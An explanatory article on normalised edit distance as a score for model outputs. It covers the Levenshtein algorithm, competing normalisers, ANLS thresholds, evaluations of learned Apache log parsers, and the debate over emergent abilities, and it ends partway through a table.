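# Edit distance as a score for model outputs, and the dangerous errors it can miss

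## How is normalised edit distance computed?

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965, in work on error-correcting codes, and it is often called Levenshtein distance. Spell checkers and programs that compare DNA sequences use it or variants of it. Normalised edit distance divides this number by a length, so that a two-letter word and a two-page document can be scored on the same scale. A score of 0 means the two strings are identical.

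Developers of machine-learning models also use the measure to grade model outputs. They compare each output with an answer they take as correct and report the average distance over a test set. This takes little computation, needs no human judge, and gives some credit for a near miss. But every symbol counts equally, so a missing minus sign adds as much to the distance as a missing full stop.

### Outputs, reference answers and scores

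A reference answer is the output that evaluators take as correct. For the question "What is the capital of Norway?" it would be "Oslo".

Many outputs also have to follow a fixed form so that software can use them. These are structured outputs: code, tables, commands, or data in JSON, a text format for labelled values. One common kind is the tool call, a structured request by a model to run a named function with given arguments:

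```
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo"}}
```

The outer braces hold two entries. "name" identifies the function, and "arguments" holds its inputs in a second pair of braces, here a single city. The model only writes this text. A separate program checks that it is valid JSON and runs the function. If the last brace is missing, an ordinary JSON reader rejects the whole string. But if the model writes "Bergen" instead of "Oslo", the function still runs and the user gets the weather for the wrong city.

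A learned parser is a trained model that turns raw text or images into labelled or structured data. For example, a log parser might turn the server log line "Connection from 10.0.0.5 closed" into "Connection from <*> closed", which keeps the fixed words and marks the part that varies.

The simplest way to grade any of these is exact match, which gives 1 if the output equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A graded score gives partial credit. Suppose the model writes "oslo" in lower case in the call above. Exact match gives 0. But the two strings are each 54 characters long and differ by one substitution, so the normalised edit distance, which is the edit distance divided by the length of the longer string, is 1/54, or about 0.02. The edit similarity is 1 minus that, or about 0.98. Which score is fairer depends on whether the weather service accepts a lower-case name, which neither score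 measures.

### The Levenshtein recurrence

Trying every possible sequence of edits would take far too long. The standard method works on prefixes instead. Let D(i, j) be the edit distance between the first i symbols of string a and the first j symbols of string b. Turning i symbols into nothing takes i deletions, and building j symbols from nothing takes j insertions, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other value follows from three neighbours:

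```
D(i, j) = the smallest of
    D(i-1, j)   + 1     (delete the i-th symbol of a)
    D(i, j-1)   + 1     (insert the j-th symbol of b)
    D(i-1, j-1) + c     (keep or substitute)

c = 0 if the two symbols are equal, otherwise 1
```

Here is the full table for "drop" against "stop".

| | | s | t | o | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **d** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **r** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
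| **o** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **p** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Where "d" meets "s", the letters differ, so the diagonal route gives 0 + 1 = 1 and the other two routes give 2 each. The cell gets the smallest value, 1. Where "r" meets "t", the letters also differ, and the diagonal route gives 1 + 1 = 2. The last two letters, "o" and "p", match, so the 2 carries along the diagonal unchanged. The bottom right cell contains the edit distance, 2, and the diagonal path back from it shows that "d" becomes "s" and "r" becomes "t".

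This is called the Wagner–Fischer algorithm, after a 1974 paper, although several people had found it independently before then. For strings of lengths m and n it fills about m × n cells, so its running time is O(mn). Comparing two answers of 1,000 characters each takes a million cells, which a computer can fill quickly, but comparing two documents of 100,000 characters each takes ten billion. A program that needs only the distance can keep just two rows in memory at a time.

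There is probably no exact method that is much faster in the worst case, though the reasons for thinking so have changed recently. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that such a method would refute the strong exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic puzzles are. In October 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently disproved the plain Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Самойлова reported in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (2026). This also disproves the strong version. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's manuscript is public, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. *Edit Distance Approximation* (2026) instead bases the limit on exact methods on the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, a weaker assumption that can hold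 even if the strong hypothesis fails, and *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives the limit from another hypothesis. Also in October 2026, OpenAI published a randomised approximation algorithm that gets within any chosen percentage of the true distance in nearly linear time, though evaluators who grade short outputs don't need it.

### Four ways to divide

A raw edit distance is hard to interpret without the lengths of the strings. Arslan and Egecioglu, in *Efficient Algorithms For Normalized Edit Distance*, give the example of two binary strings that differ in one bit. The edit distance is 1 whether the strings are 1,000 bits long or two bits long, although most people would call the longer pair almost equal and nobody would say that of the shorter pair.

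Evaluators disagree about what to divide the edit distance by, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose the reference answer is "ok" and the output is "denied". The words share no letters, so changing one into the other takes at least two substitutions and four insertions, a distance of 6.

| Normaliser | Formula | Reference "ok", output "denied" | Reference "denied", output "ok" |
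|---|---|---|---|
| Reference length | d ÷ length of reference | 3 | 1 |
| Longer length | d ÷ length of longer string | 1 | 1 |
| Yujian–Bo | 2d ÷ (sum of both lengths + d) | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Marzal–Vidal | lowest cost per step of an edit path | 1 | 1 |

The relative edit distance is the edit distance divided by the reference length. It is easy to explain as the number of edits per reference character, but it has no upper limit. If a model outputs 1,000 characters when the reference answer is "ok", and none of them match, the score is 500. One such output in a test set of 1,000 items adds 0.5 to the average. The score also depends on which string is used as the reference, as the last two columns show.

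Normalised edit distance can be computed by dividing the edit distance by the length of the longer string. The result stays between 0 and 1 because the distance can never exceed that length, and swapping the strings doesn't change it. *Many Flavors of Edit Distance* (2024) uses this definition, and also defines a second measure that allows only insertions and deletions and divides by the sum of the two lengths. For "stop" and "stoop", the first gives 1/5 and the second 1/9, so readers need to know which formula produced a score.

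Li Yujian and Liu Bo published the third formula in 2007, and it is usually labelled with their given names. It also stays between 0 and 1, but it reaches 1 only when one of the strings is empty. Two completely different strings of equal length n have distance n, so the formula gives 2n/3n, or two thirds. A score of 0.67 therefore does not mean that the output is one third right.

The fourth normaliser comes from *Computation of normalized edit distance and applications* (Marzal and Vidal, 1993). An edit path lists every step from one string to the other, including steps that keep a symbol unchanged, which have weight 0. The normalised distance is the lowest ratio of total weight to number of steps over all paths. *When Is the Normalized Edit Distance over Non-Uniform Weights a Metric?* (Fisman and Tzarfati, 2024) illustrates this with "Jane" and "John". Keeping the "J" and substituting the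 other three letters has a total weight of 3 over four steps, a ratio of 3/4. Another path keeps "J", changes "a" to "o", inserts "h", keeps "n" and deletes "e". Its total weight is also 3, but it has five steps, so the distance is 3/5. "ok" and "denied" share no letters, so every step has weight 1 and every path has a ratio of 1.

Marzal and Vidal showed that computing the ordinary edit distance and then dividing by the length of its path does not always give the normalised distance. Arslan and Egecioglu give a small example, in which an insertion has weight 9, a deletion 7 and a substitution 5, and "aba" is turned into "bab". Three substitutions have the lowest total weight, 15, which is 5 per step. Deleting the first "a", keeping "ba" and inserting a final "b" has a total weight of 16, but this is spread over four steps, so the weight per step is only 4. A program therefore has to search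 directly for the path with the lowest weight per step. Marzal and Vidal's algorithm took O(mn²) time, where n is the shorter length. Arslan and Egecioglu reduced this to O(mn log n) when the weight depends only on the type of edit.

The evidence is mixed on whether the extra work improves accuracy. Marzal and Vidal reported that their distance recognised handwritten digits consistently better than both the raw count and the versions that divide afterwards. Fifteen years later de la Higuera and Micó (2008), in *A Contextual Normalised Edit Distance*, ran a similar test on the outlines of handwritten digits, encoded as strings. The raw distance misclassified 6.19% of them, Yujian–Bo 5.19%, Marzal–Vidal 5.04%, and division by the longer length, the simplest of the three normalisations, 4.85%. All three lowered the error by at least one percentage point, but the choice among them changed it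 by at most about a third of a point.

### The triangle inequality

A distance is a metric if it is zero only for identical objects, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. Ordinary edit distance is a metric, but dividing it by a length can produce a score that is not.

Dividing edit distance by the length of the longer string can violate the triangle inequality. The distance from "ab" to "aba" is 1/3, since one insertion separates them and the longer string has three letters. The distance from "aba" to "ba" is also 1/3. But "ab" and "ba" are two edits apart and have two letters each, so the distance between them is 1, which is more than the total of 2/3 through "aba". The Yujian–Bo and Marzal–Vidal formulas both give 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 for these pairs, which just satisfies the inequality.

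The triangle inequality is mainly useful for search. Suppose a program is looking for the stored string nearest to a query, and has already measured the distance from every stored string to some landmark string. If the query is 0.9 from the landmark and a stored string is 0.1 from it, the two must be at least 0.8 apart, so the program can skip comparing them if it has already found a closer string. Without the inequality, this shortcut can discard the true nearest match. De la Higuera and Micó tested their distances in a search method of this kind. A metric can also help with finding near-copies of test items in a large training set, but it isn't needed for comparing each output with its one reference answer, because that comparison involves no third string.

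Marzal and Vidal's normalised edit distance violates the triangle inequality for some choices of edit costs. For almost thirty years, nobody knew whether the inequality holds when every insertion, deletion and substitution costs 1. Fisman and colleagues (2022) proved that it does in *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric*.

A detour through a third string can have a lower total normalised cost than the direct path. Symbols that the first leg inserts and the second leg deletes make both legs longer, and each leg's cost is divided by its length. Fisman and Tzarfati show that this can happen when edit costs are unequal. Suppose inserting or deleting an "a" costs 0.1 and every other edit costs 1. Going directly from "a" to "b" by deleting one letter and inserting the other costs 1.1 over two steps, or 0.55. Going through "baaaa" costs 1.4 over five steps (0.28)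 for the first leg and 0.4 over five steps (0.08) for the second, a total of 0.36. With unit costs, the extra steps can't lower the ratio, because each costs 1 and the ratio is never above 1.

Fisman and Tzarfati later found the exact conditions for unequal costs. One is that inserting or deleting a symbol must cost at least half of the largest distance the measure can produce. An evaluator who assigns near-zero costs to harmless symbols, to give serious ones more weight, may therefore lose the triangle inequality, though this matters little if the distance is used only for grading.

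### Characters, tokens and words

The recurrence works on any sequence of symbols, so someone has to choose whether a symbol is a character or a word. Suppose the reference answer is "big file", the two outputs are "big files" and "enormous file", and each distance is divided by the longer length. Counted in characters, the first output scores 1/9, about 0.11, and the second scores 8/13, about 0.62. Counted in words, both score 0.5 because each has one of its two words wrong. Word-level scoring therefore penalises a stray plural as much as a completely different adjective, while character-level scoring penalises differences in spelling, which is also a poor guide to meaning.

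Tokens, the pieces in which a language model reads and writes text, lie in between and are often a word or part of one. If a model's tokeniser splits "files" into "file" and "s", the first output above is one insertion away, and dividing by three tokens gives 0.33. A different tokeniser may give a different figure for the same two strings.

The distance also depends on how characters are stored. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to letters, can store "é" as one symbol or as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent. A program that compares raw symbols counts two edits between the two spellings of "café" and reports a distance of 0.4, though the words look identical. Converting both strings to the same form first removes the problem.

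*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) computes edit distance over words rather than characters. Its benchmark contains 713 research papers, each altered to include an error, and the models under test have to quote the faulty passage. The researchers rejected character counts as too harsh on small differences in wording, punctuation and formatting. That is true when a model swaps one word for a longer synonym, but a word count is harsher on a single-letter slip, as the "big files" example shows. Their other reason is stronger. Unlike a simple tally of shared words, edit distance takes account of order, so it distinguishes "A is better than B" from "B is better than A".

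### Truncation and averaging

Models often add text after the answer. Suppose the reference answer is 100 characters long, and the output reproduces it exactly and then adds 100 characters of explanation. The edit distance is 100. Dividing by the reference length gives 1, the same score as a completely wrong answer of the right length. Dividing by the longer of the two lengths gives 0.5. If the evaluator first cuts the output to the length of the reference answer, the score is 0, which is perfect. Cutting is sensible if the extra text is chatter, but much less so if it is a second command that the software would run.

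Xi and colleagues split the model's quotation and the true passage into sentences, then look for the run of consecutive sentences in one that best matches the whole of the other. A model is therefore not penalised for quoting a little too much or too little. To prevent a model from guaranteeing a match by quoting the entire paper, they allow at most ten excerpts, none longer than the longest true passage. They count an error as found when the similarity exceeds 0.5, a cut-off they set by hand on a small number of examples, or when a second language model judges that the excerpt matches.

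The last step is to average over the test set, and there are two common ways to do it. One takes the mean of the per-item scores, and the other divides the total number of edits by the total number of reference characters. Suppose a model writes "no" where the reference answer is "ok", which is two edits over two characters, and then reproduces a 98-character answer perfectly. The per-item mean is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, while the pooled score is 2/100 = 0.02. Pooling weights each answer by its length, so it gives very little weight to an error in a short answer such as "ok" or "no", even though that answer can contain the whole decision.

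### ANLS and its threshold

One variant adds a cut-off to the score itself. Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, asked models questions about photographs whose answers were written somewhere in the picture, on a shop sign or a bus. A model could pick out the right sign and still misread a letter, and exact match would give it nothing. They proposed the average normalised Levenshtein similarity, or ANLS. For each question:

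```
NL    = edit distance / length of the longer string
score = 1 - NL    if NL is below 0.5
score = 0         otherwise
```

If a question has several acceptable answers, the best score counts. ANLS is the average over all questions, so 1 is perfect.

The threshold is meant to separate misreading the right text, which should lower the score slightly, from choosing the wrong text, which should score zero. Without a cut-off, even unrelated words would get some credit for letters they happen to share. Biten and colleagues reasoned that an output with half of its characters wrong is probably the wrong piece of text. In one of their examples, the reference answer is "kia" and a text-reading system returned "kin", which is one edit in three characters, for a score of 0.67. The score spread to questions about documents and charts, and *ViInfographicVQA* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, still uses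 it with the same threshold.

A small distance is only weak evidence that the model chose the right text, although a large distance is good evidence that it chose the wrong one. An oven temperature of 850 instead of 350 also scores 0.67. Some of the models in the 2019 paper could only choose from a fixed list of 5,000 answers, which contained the correct answer to just 41% of the questions. Biten and colleagues calculated, for another purpose, that the best ANLS such a model could reach was 0.74, by always picking the entry closest in spelling. This means that on the questions where every available answer was wrong, the closest one scored more than 0.5 on average.

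The cut-off can also be too severe. *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation* (2023), a benchmark of questions about long documents, measured human performance by asking trained linguists to answer part of the test. They scored 74.76 out of 100, and much of what they lost was due to format. "Eagle" against "an eagle" gets 0.625. The date "1958-04-29" against "4-29-58" gets 0, and so does "Clemson University" against "Clemson University, Clemson South Carolina", because the extra words make up more than half of the longer string. These are benign variations, differences from the reference answer that don't change its meaning. A later version, ANLS*, extends the score to lists and nested fields.

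Implementations also differ in how they treat a score of exactly 0.5. The original formula gives 0 when exactly half of the characters are wrong. *EKTVQA* (2021) describes the rule as setting scores below 0.5 to zero, which leaves a score of exactly 0.5 unchanged. This case arises easily with short answers. If the reference answer is "42" and the model writes "47", the original formula gives 0 and the rule as *EKTVQA* describes it gives 0.5.

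## What has edit distance shown about learned log parsers?

Programs write logs, usually with one line for each event. Engineers read them to find out why a service failed or whether someone attacked it. Most programs have their own log format, but the tools that analyse logs work best with a common one, so somebody has to write and maintain a converter for each format. This is a lot of work in a large system, which can have thousands of components. Researchers have trained models to parse the logs into a common format instead, and some grade the models by edit distance.

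Apache, a widely used web server, writes a line for each request it receives. Here is a short example, with the output of a perfect parser below it:

```
10.0.0.5 - ana [04/Mar/2026:09:15:02 +0000] "GET /cart HTTP/1.1" 500 1042
hhhhhhhh_l_uuu_[tttttttttttttttttttttttttt]_"rrrrrrrrrrrrrrrrrr"_sss_bbbb
```

The parser replaces each character in a field with that field's letter, and each space between fields with an underscore. The letters are "h" for the address of the visitor's computer, "l" for a login field that is nearly always a dash, "u" for the user name, "t" for the time, "r" for the request, "s" for the status code and "b" for the number of bytes sent. A status code of 200 means the request succeeded, 404 means the page was missing and 500 means the server failed. Once every character has a label, software can cut the line into fields and convert it to any other format.

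### Grouping accuracy and wrong templates

Most older log parsers instead reduce each message to a template, such as "Connection from <*> closed", and group messages by template. The standard score is parsing accuracy, the share of messages whose group contains all the messages from the same print statement and no others. If a parser puts three messages in separate groups, but two of them came from the same print statement, only the other message counts as correct and the accuracy is 1/3.

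This score ignores the text of the template. In *Self-Supervised Log Parsing*, Nedelkoski, Bogatinovski and colleagues (2020) give the example of a statement that prints "VM created successfully". If a parser returns the word "Template" for all of these messages and no others, its accuracy on them is perfect. Yet the edit distance between the two strings is at least 15, because their lengths differ by 15 characters. The researchers therefore added edit distance as a score.

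They used both scores to compare their own parser, NuLog, with twelve others on ten sets of 2,000 log messages. NuLog hides each word of a message in turn and predicts it from the rest. It treats a word that is easy to predict as part of the template and any other word as a variable.

On the Apache error messages, which have only six templates, NuLog and most of the other parsers grouped every message correctly. But NuLog's templates averaged 11.7 edits from the reference answers, and no parser averaged below 10.2. Formatting may explain some of this distance. AEL and Drain, which use different methods, had exactly the same average, 10.2175, perhaps because they shared a convention that the reference answers did not follow.

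Grouping accuracy and edit distance can also rank parsers in opposite orders. On logs from Spark, a system for processing large datasets, NuLog grouped every message correctly and Drain grouped 92% correctly, but Drain's templates were an average of 3.5 edits from the correct ones, while NuLog's were 12.1 edits away. On the Mac logs, LogMine grouped 87% of messages correctly and NuLog 82%, but LogMine's average distance was 17.1 edits and NuLog's was 2.9. Grouping matters more to an engineer counting events, and the templates matter more to one extracting values from the messages.

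### Labelling every character

Template parsers usually compare many messages from the same program to find which parts vary. Rand and Miranskyy (2021), in *On Automatic Parsing of Log Records*, wanted to parse a single line without seeing any others. They treated the task as machine translation from a log line into a string of labels like the one above.

Training a translation model takes a large number of examples with correct labels, and real logs don't come with labels. Rand and Miranskyy therefore wrote a program that produces fake Apache lines together with their labels. It can arrange up to 15 kinds of field in any order. Apache's "common" format has the seven fields in the example above, and its "combined" format adds the page the visitor came from and a description of the visitor's browser. The main training sets differed in how closely they resembled the test logs, which all use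 the combined format or something very close to it:

| Training set | Lines | Formats |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 100,000 | all combined |
| Easy | 20,000 | about 40% combined, 24% common, 36% random |
| Medium | 100,000 | about half common, half random |
| Hard | 100,000 | all random |

The three test logs were real. Two recorded traffic from web vulnerability scanners, which are programs that probe a site for weaknesses, and the third was a public sample of ordinary server traffic. The logs had 7,314, 6,539 and 10,000 lines, with median line lengths of 238, 238 and 231 characters.

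Rand and Miranskyy scored the models by relative edit distance, which is the edit distance divided by the length of the log line. Their best models were LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running memory of it. The hard training set contained no lines in the combined format, but the model trained on it had a median distance of at most 0.28 on each test log, and at least 90% of lines were within 0.43. With the trivial training set, the median was between 0.04 and 0.06.

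A distance of 0.28 is large for this task, since in a line of 238 characters it means about 67 edits, enough to get several fields wrong. Rand and Miranskyy wrote that the quality was "not adequate for the practitioner at this stage", but presented the result as evidence that the approach could work. Some outputs were much worse. The worst score of the model trained on the trivial set was 2.18, which is possible only if the output was more than twice as long as the line it was supposed to label.

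### A comparison of 396 models

A much larger experiment followed in 2026, with the same four training sets and the same three test logs. It compared four designs:

- an LSTM like the one from 2021
- a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the line both forwards and backwards
- a Transformer, which relates every position in the line to every other and so becomes expensive on long lines
- Mamba, a newer design that also keeps a running memory but is much faster to train

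The researchers trained two versions each of the two LSTMs and Mamba, one that reads characters and one that reads words. The Transformer read only words, with its input limited to 256, 756 or 4,188 tokens. For each of these nine configurations and each of the four training sets, they trained one model on all the data, five on random halves and five on random tenths, for a total of 396 models. The training took almost three years of computing time on a single graphics processor.

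The Transformer did best, with a mean relative edit distance of 0.111, compared with 0.145 for Mamba, 0.186 for the LSTM and 0.265 for the bidirectional LSTM. The researchers concluded that Transformers reduce parsing error by 23.4%, which is the gap between the Transformer's and Mamba's scores as a share of Mamba's.

The detailed results look quite different. These are the means for models trained on all the data, with the Transformer limited to 256 tokens and the other models reading characters:

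| Training set | Transformer | Mamba | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Easy | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Medium | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Hard | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| All four | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Mamba scores best on three of the four training sets, and its overall mean edit distance is little more than half of the Transformer's. The headline figures appear to come from the hard set, the only one where the Transformer scores best. Three of them are close to the hard set's values, but the bidirectional LSTM's 0.265 is well below the 0.34 reported there. So the headline result is about how well a model handles a format it has never seen. That may be the most useful thing to know about a parser, but it doesn't show that Transformers parse logs best in general.

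Even on the hard set, the Transformer's lead is small and depends on the amount of data. With five models of each kind trained on random halves of the set, the Transformer's mean edit distance was 0.13 and Mamba's was 0.15. With random tenths, Mamba was slightly ahead, at 0.15 to the Transformer's 0.16.

The results for the full training sets also come from a single model each, and single models varied a great deal. On the easy set, the Transformer's mean edit distance was 0.11 with a tenth of the data, 0.09 with half and 0.24 with all of it. More data should not more than double the error, so the model trained on the full set probably came from an unlucky training run. Among the Transformers with the longest input limit, the one trained on the whole hard set did even worse, with a mean between 0.67 and 0.84 on each test log, while those trained on half of it had means between 0.08 and 0.17.

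The researchers tested whether the differences were statistically significant, and most were. But these tests compared scores line by line, and thousands of lines from one model can't show how a second model of the same design would have done. The headline gap of 0.034 is small compared with the variation between such models.

### Characters, words and brackets

Models that read characters did much better than models that read words. When trained on all the data, Mamba had a mean edit distance of 0.09 with characters and 0.19 with words, and the LSTM had 0.19 with characters and 0.39 with words.

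The researchers acknowledged that their score favours character-level models. Before scoring a word-level model, they converted its output back into a string with one label per character. A small mistake about where a word begins or ends can therefore add several edits, even if the model put nearly everything in the right field. They advised readers to interpret the character-level models' advantage in light of the metric, and not as a general fact about parsing. Some of the advantage is probably real, though, because in three of the four training sets, between 3% and 4% of the words were outside the word-level models' vocabulary, while no characters were outside the character-level models' vocabulary.

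This bias also affects the comparison between designs, because the Transformer read words while the other models in the table read characters. The Transformer still won on the hard set. When Mamba also read words, its hard-set mean was between 0.21 and 0.33 on each test log, compared with 0.09 to 0.16 for the Transformer. The Transformer also beat the word-level Mamba on the trivial set, but generally lost to it on the easy and medium sets. Mamba's clear overall lead therefore depends partly on reading characters.

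Punctuation had a surprisingly large effect. The fake lines in the trivial set left out the square brackets that real Apache logs put around the time, and two of the real logs had an extra quotation mark at the start of each line. When the researchers scored models trained on this set on an adjusted version of the test logs, the Transformer's mean fell from 0.08 to 0.01 on the first log, from 0.07 to 0.01 on the second and from 0.14 to 0.04 on the third. Much of its original error seems to have come from an unfamiliar layout, which a few lines of ordinary code could have corrected.

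### Outliers

On these adjusted logs, the Transformer's median edit distance was 0.00, so it parsed at least half of the lines perfectly or almost perfectly. The mean was 0.03, but 15.21% of the lines were outliers, which seems worrying given the low mean.

An outlier here need not be a bad error. The counts in the experiment fit the usual rule for box plots, under which a score is an outlier if it lies above the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that range. If the middle half runs from 0 to 0.02, every score above 0.05 is an outlier. A line of 238 characters exceeds that score if it has at least 12 wrong labels. When most lines are nearly perfect, the rule therefore flags many lines with fairly small errors.

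The parser with the fewest outliers can also be one of the worst. The Transformers with the longest input limit and all the training data had a mean score of 0.36 and a median of 0.30, but no outliers. The middle half of their scores ran from 0.06 to 0.63, so a line would have needed a score of about 1.5 to count as an outlier, and none scored above 1.

The percentiles are more informative. On the adjusted sample of ordinary traffic, a tenth of the Transformer's scores were 0.17 or higher, a twentieth were 0.30 or higher, and the worst was 0.92. So some of the 15% were serious failures, including lines with nearly a third or more of their labels wrong.

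Mamba had a similar problem in its best condition, which was training on the trivial set. Its mean score on one of the scanner logs was 0.02, and 99% of lines scored 0.06 or less, but the worst line scored 0.85 and needed 3,734 edits. Those two numbers imply a line of about 4,400 characters, so it was probably the longest line in that log, which has 4,398. Very long requests are rare in ordinary traffic, and attackers sometimes send them to overload a program or smuggle in commands, so this may be a line that a security team would want to read.

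### The status code

Relative edit distance weights each field in proportion to its length. Suppose a parser's only error in a 238-character line is to label the three digits of the status code as part of the byte count. Correcting this takes three substitutions, so the score is 3/238, or about 0.013. If the parser instead mislabels the 110-character description of the visitor's browser, the score is 110/238, or about 0.46, which is about 37 times as high.

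For most purposes, the status code is more important than the browser description. If the parser never finds the code, a monitoring program can't raise an alarm when too many requests end in code 500. The browser description is useful for statistics and for spotting some automated visitors, but a service can usually run for a while without it.

A parser that mislabelled the status code in every line, but did everything else perfectly, would have an average edit distance of about 0.013, which is better than every mean in the table above, including Mamba's 0.02. There is no evidence that any of the models failed this way, but the averages can't rule it out, and the researchers did not report accuracy for each field.

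Edit distance can also understate errors in the position of labels. Software matches labels to characters by position, so the 66th label belongs to the 66th character. If a model leaves out one label near the start, every later label moves one place to the left. In the example at the beginning of this section, the status code would then be a space followed by "50". Every later field would be wrong at its edges, but the edit distance would be only 1, because inserting the missing label corrects them all. A program can catch this error by checking that the output is as long as the input, unless the model also adds an extra label at the end.

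### Comparison with large language models

The researchers also tested general-purpose language models on 400 log lines. The prompt included an explanation of the label for each field, one worked example and the number of characters the output should have. Providing the length is fair because the output is always as long as the input, and any program can count the characters. Before scoring, the researchers removed surrounding spaces and code formatting and kept only the first non-empty line.

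GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, had a relative edit distance of 0.002 without any training on the fake logs. That is more than 50 times better than the Transformer's 0.111. If accuracy is all that matters, there is little reason to train a small parser for Apache logs.

A small parser costs money to train but is then cheap to run. With a hosted language model, a company pays for each line it sends, and a busy server can write millions of lines a day. The character-level version of Mamba has only about 130,000 parameters and took less than half a millisecond per line on a graphics processor. The researchers were cautious about their cost estimates because prices change quickly and a company could send only the difficult lines to the larger model. This last option seems the most sensible, if the small parser can tell which lines are difficult.

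Even a parser with an average score of 0.002 can make errors that matter. Over 400 lines, that average totals 0.8, which could come from a single line with 80% of its labels wrong, or from a mislabelled status code in about 63 lines (roughly one in six). An engineer would see these as very different parsers, even though they would have the same average.

### The case for using edit distance

Many studies of log parsing use a binary score, such as exact match. The researchers preferred edit distance because it also captures partial correctness, and they reported both the raw and the relative distance so that long lines would not distort the results.

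Their results support this. None of the character-level LSTMs trained on all the data, in either version, labelled a single test line perfectly, and every line needed at least 5 edits. Exact match would have given all eight of these models a score of 0, hiding the difference between the best, with a mean edit-distance score of 0.14, and the worst, with 0.34.

But this argument supports partial credit in general, and edit distance is only one way to give it. The researchers also suggested scoring whole fields, for example by the share that the parser labels correctly. A line in the combined format has nine fields, so a wrong status code would change the score by 1/9, or about 0.11, instead of 0.013.

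## When is partial credit better than exact match?

Exact match gives a near miss the same 0 as nonsense. This matters little if a model gets most answers exactly right, but on a hard task exact match can hide a single model's improvement or the difference between a good model and a bad one, as it would have with some of the log parsers. Researchers have therefore used graded scores both to measure how models improve and to train them.

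### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argues that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, gives three-digit addition as one example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If useful abilities can appear this suddenly, harmful ones might too.

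Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness came from the choice of metric. An answer of several tokens is an exact match only if every token is right. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p). Here are the two scores for an answer of five tokens, as p rises in equal steps:

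| p | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The model improves by the same amount each time, but exact match stays near zero for the first few steps and then shoots up.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As the models got larger, performance jumped under exact match but improved smoothly under token edit distance, which counts edits in tokens instead of characters. They also generated more test questions and found that the smaller models' accuracy was above chance, but too low to detect with a small test set.

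Critics replied that getting more digits right is not the same as getting better at arithmetic. Berti and colleagues use the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answers 2724 and 9723 are both one edit away from the correct one, but the first is off by 7,000 and the second by 1. An answer can also be close in value but have every digit wrong, such as 1999 when the correct answer is 2000.

This objection is right about what edit distance measures, but it doesn't fully answer Schaeffer and his co-authors. If the simple model above holds, the share of correct digits predicts well when a model will start getting whole sums right, even if its wrong answers are useless. So it matters whether edit distance tracks exact match in practice. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) examined this on a task in which models unscramble words. As the models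 grew, token edit distance improved steadily at first and then levelled off, while exact match rose sharply beyond a certain size. The two scores were only weakly correlated, and edit distance barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones. This was a preliminary analysis of a single task, and the score that Wu and Lo tried in place of edit distance also tracked exact match poorly.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Berti and colleagues list tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, where scores jump even with partial credit. They also describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained at least 200 small models at each size, differing only in their random starting points. Near the size where the ability appeared, the models split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded, but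 the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. Both sides of the dispute could claim some support from this result.

Partial credit can reveal progress that exact match misses, but a smooth rise in the score doesn't show when the model will become good enough to use.

### Output length

The formula p^L also suggests that the gap between exact match and a graded score should grow with answer length. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test. In its benchmark, DSR-Bench, models work through operations on data structures, such as lists, trees and networks, and give the final result. He, Li and colleagues normally score these results by exact match, but they also scored GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, by Levenshtein similarity.

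GPT-4.1 scored 0.82 by Levenshtein similarity but only 0.31 by exact match on breadth-first search, which involves listing the points of a network in order of their distance from a starting point. It scored 0.66 on both measures when asked for the depth of a tree, where the answer is a single number. Judged only by Levenshtein similarity, the model would seem better at searching networks than at measuring trees, although its exact-match score was more than twice as high on the tree task.

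The two scores can also be used to calculate the average Levenshtein score of the wrong answers. Correct answers score 1 on both measures, so this average is the difference between the two scores divided by the share of wrong answers. For the network search, it is (0.82 − 0.31) / 0.69, or about 0.74.

| Task | Exact match | Levenshtein | Average credit for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of a search tree | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
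| Breadth-first search of a network | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Building a red-black tree | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
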